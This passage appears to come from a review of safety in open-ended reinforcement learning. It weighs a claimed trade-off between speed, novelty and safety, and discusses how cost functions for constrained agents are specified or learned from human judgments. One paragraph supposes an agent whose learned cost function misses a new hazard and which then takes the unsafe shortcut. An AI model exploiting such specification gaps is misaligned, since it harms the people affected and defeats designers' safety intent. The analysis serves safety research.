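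The paper makes the stronger claim that no open-ended system can maximize speed, novelty and safety together, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. As an example, it cites OpenClaw's public library of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows rapid growth alongside poor security, but not that better security would have made the skills less varied.

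Some earlier experiments count against the strong form of the claim. The return requirement for the Mars rovers and the safety filter for the robot car in the Circle task both improved learning by preventing failures that would have wasted training. The claim is more plausible for a system that already avoids such failures, because making it any safer would require avoiding risky trials that are useful for learning.

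Sheth and colleagues acknowledge the objection that safety mechanisms may be ineffective or so restrictive that they remove the benefits of open-endedness. They reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad limits on development. They would allow freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine, where a failure could do serious or irreversible harm. These priorities are sensible, but the paper proposes research directions and does not measure how much any of these constraints would reduce discovery.

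### The problem of specifying costs

All of these methods depend on somebody specifying what counts as harm. Designers often write reward functions that fail to express what they want, and Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constrained reinforcement learning only moves this problem to the cost function, which a constrained agent also needs. An error in the cost function can make the agent unsafe even if it satisfies its constraint.

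They reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn from people. A program that can infer a reward function from human judgments can also infer a cost function, so nobody has to write either by hand. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn, because a learner usually needs less data when the form of the problem narrows the set of possible answers.

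The reply shows that designers don't have to write every cost by hand, but a learned cost function can still be wrong. This matters more in an open-ended curriculum because people can judge only the situations that exist at the time. A cost function trained on examples of robots bumping into furniture may not assign a suitable cost to touching a hot stove introduced in a later task. If it assigns no cost, the agent has no reason to avoid touching the stove and may learn to do so as a shortcut.

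There is still a good argument for keeping a separate cost function in this setting. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the incentives in an open-ended search are usually an indirect means to what its designers want. Biological evolution, for example, favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, and intelligence emerged as a by-product. When rewards change from task to task and serve mainly to keep the agent learning, they may carry very little information about safety. A shared cost function lets designers state directly what the agent should avoid in every task.

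Ray and colleagues recommend testing constraints combined with requirements learned from people. For an open-ended curriculum, researchers could train a cost function on human judgments of early tasks. They could then test the function on tasks the generator creates later, measuring how many harmful events it misses and how many harmless ones it penalizes.
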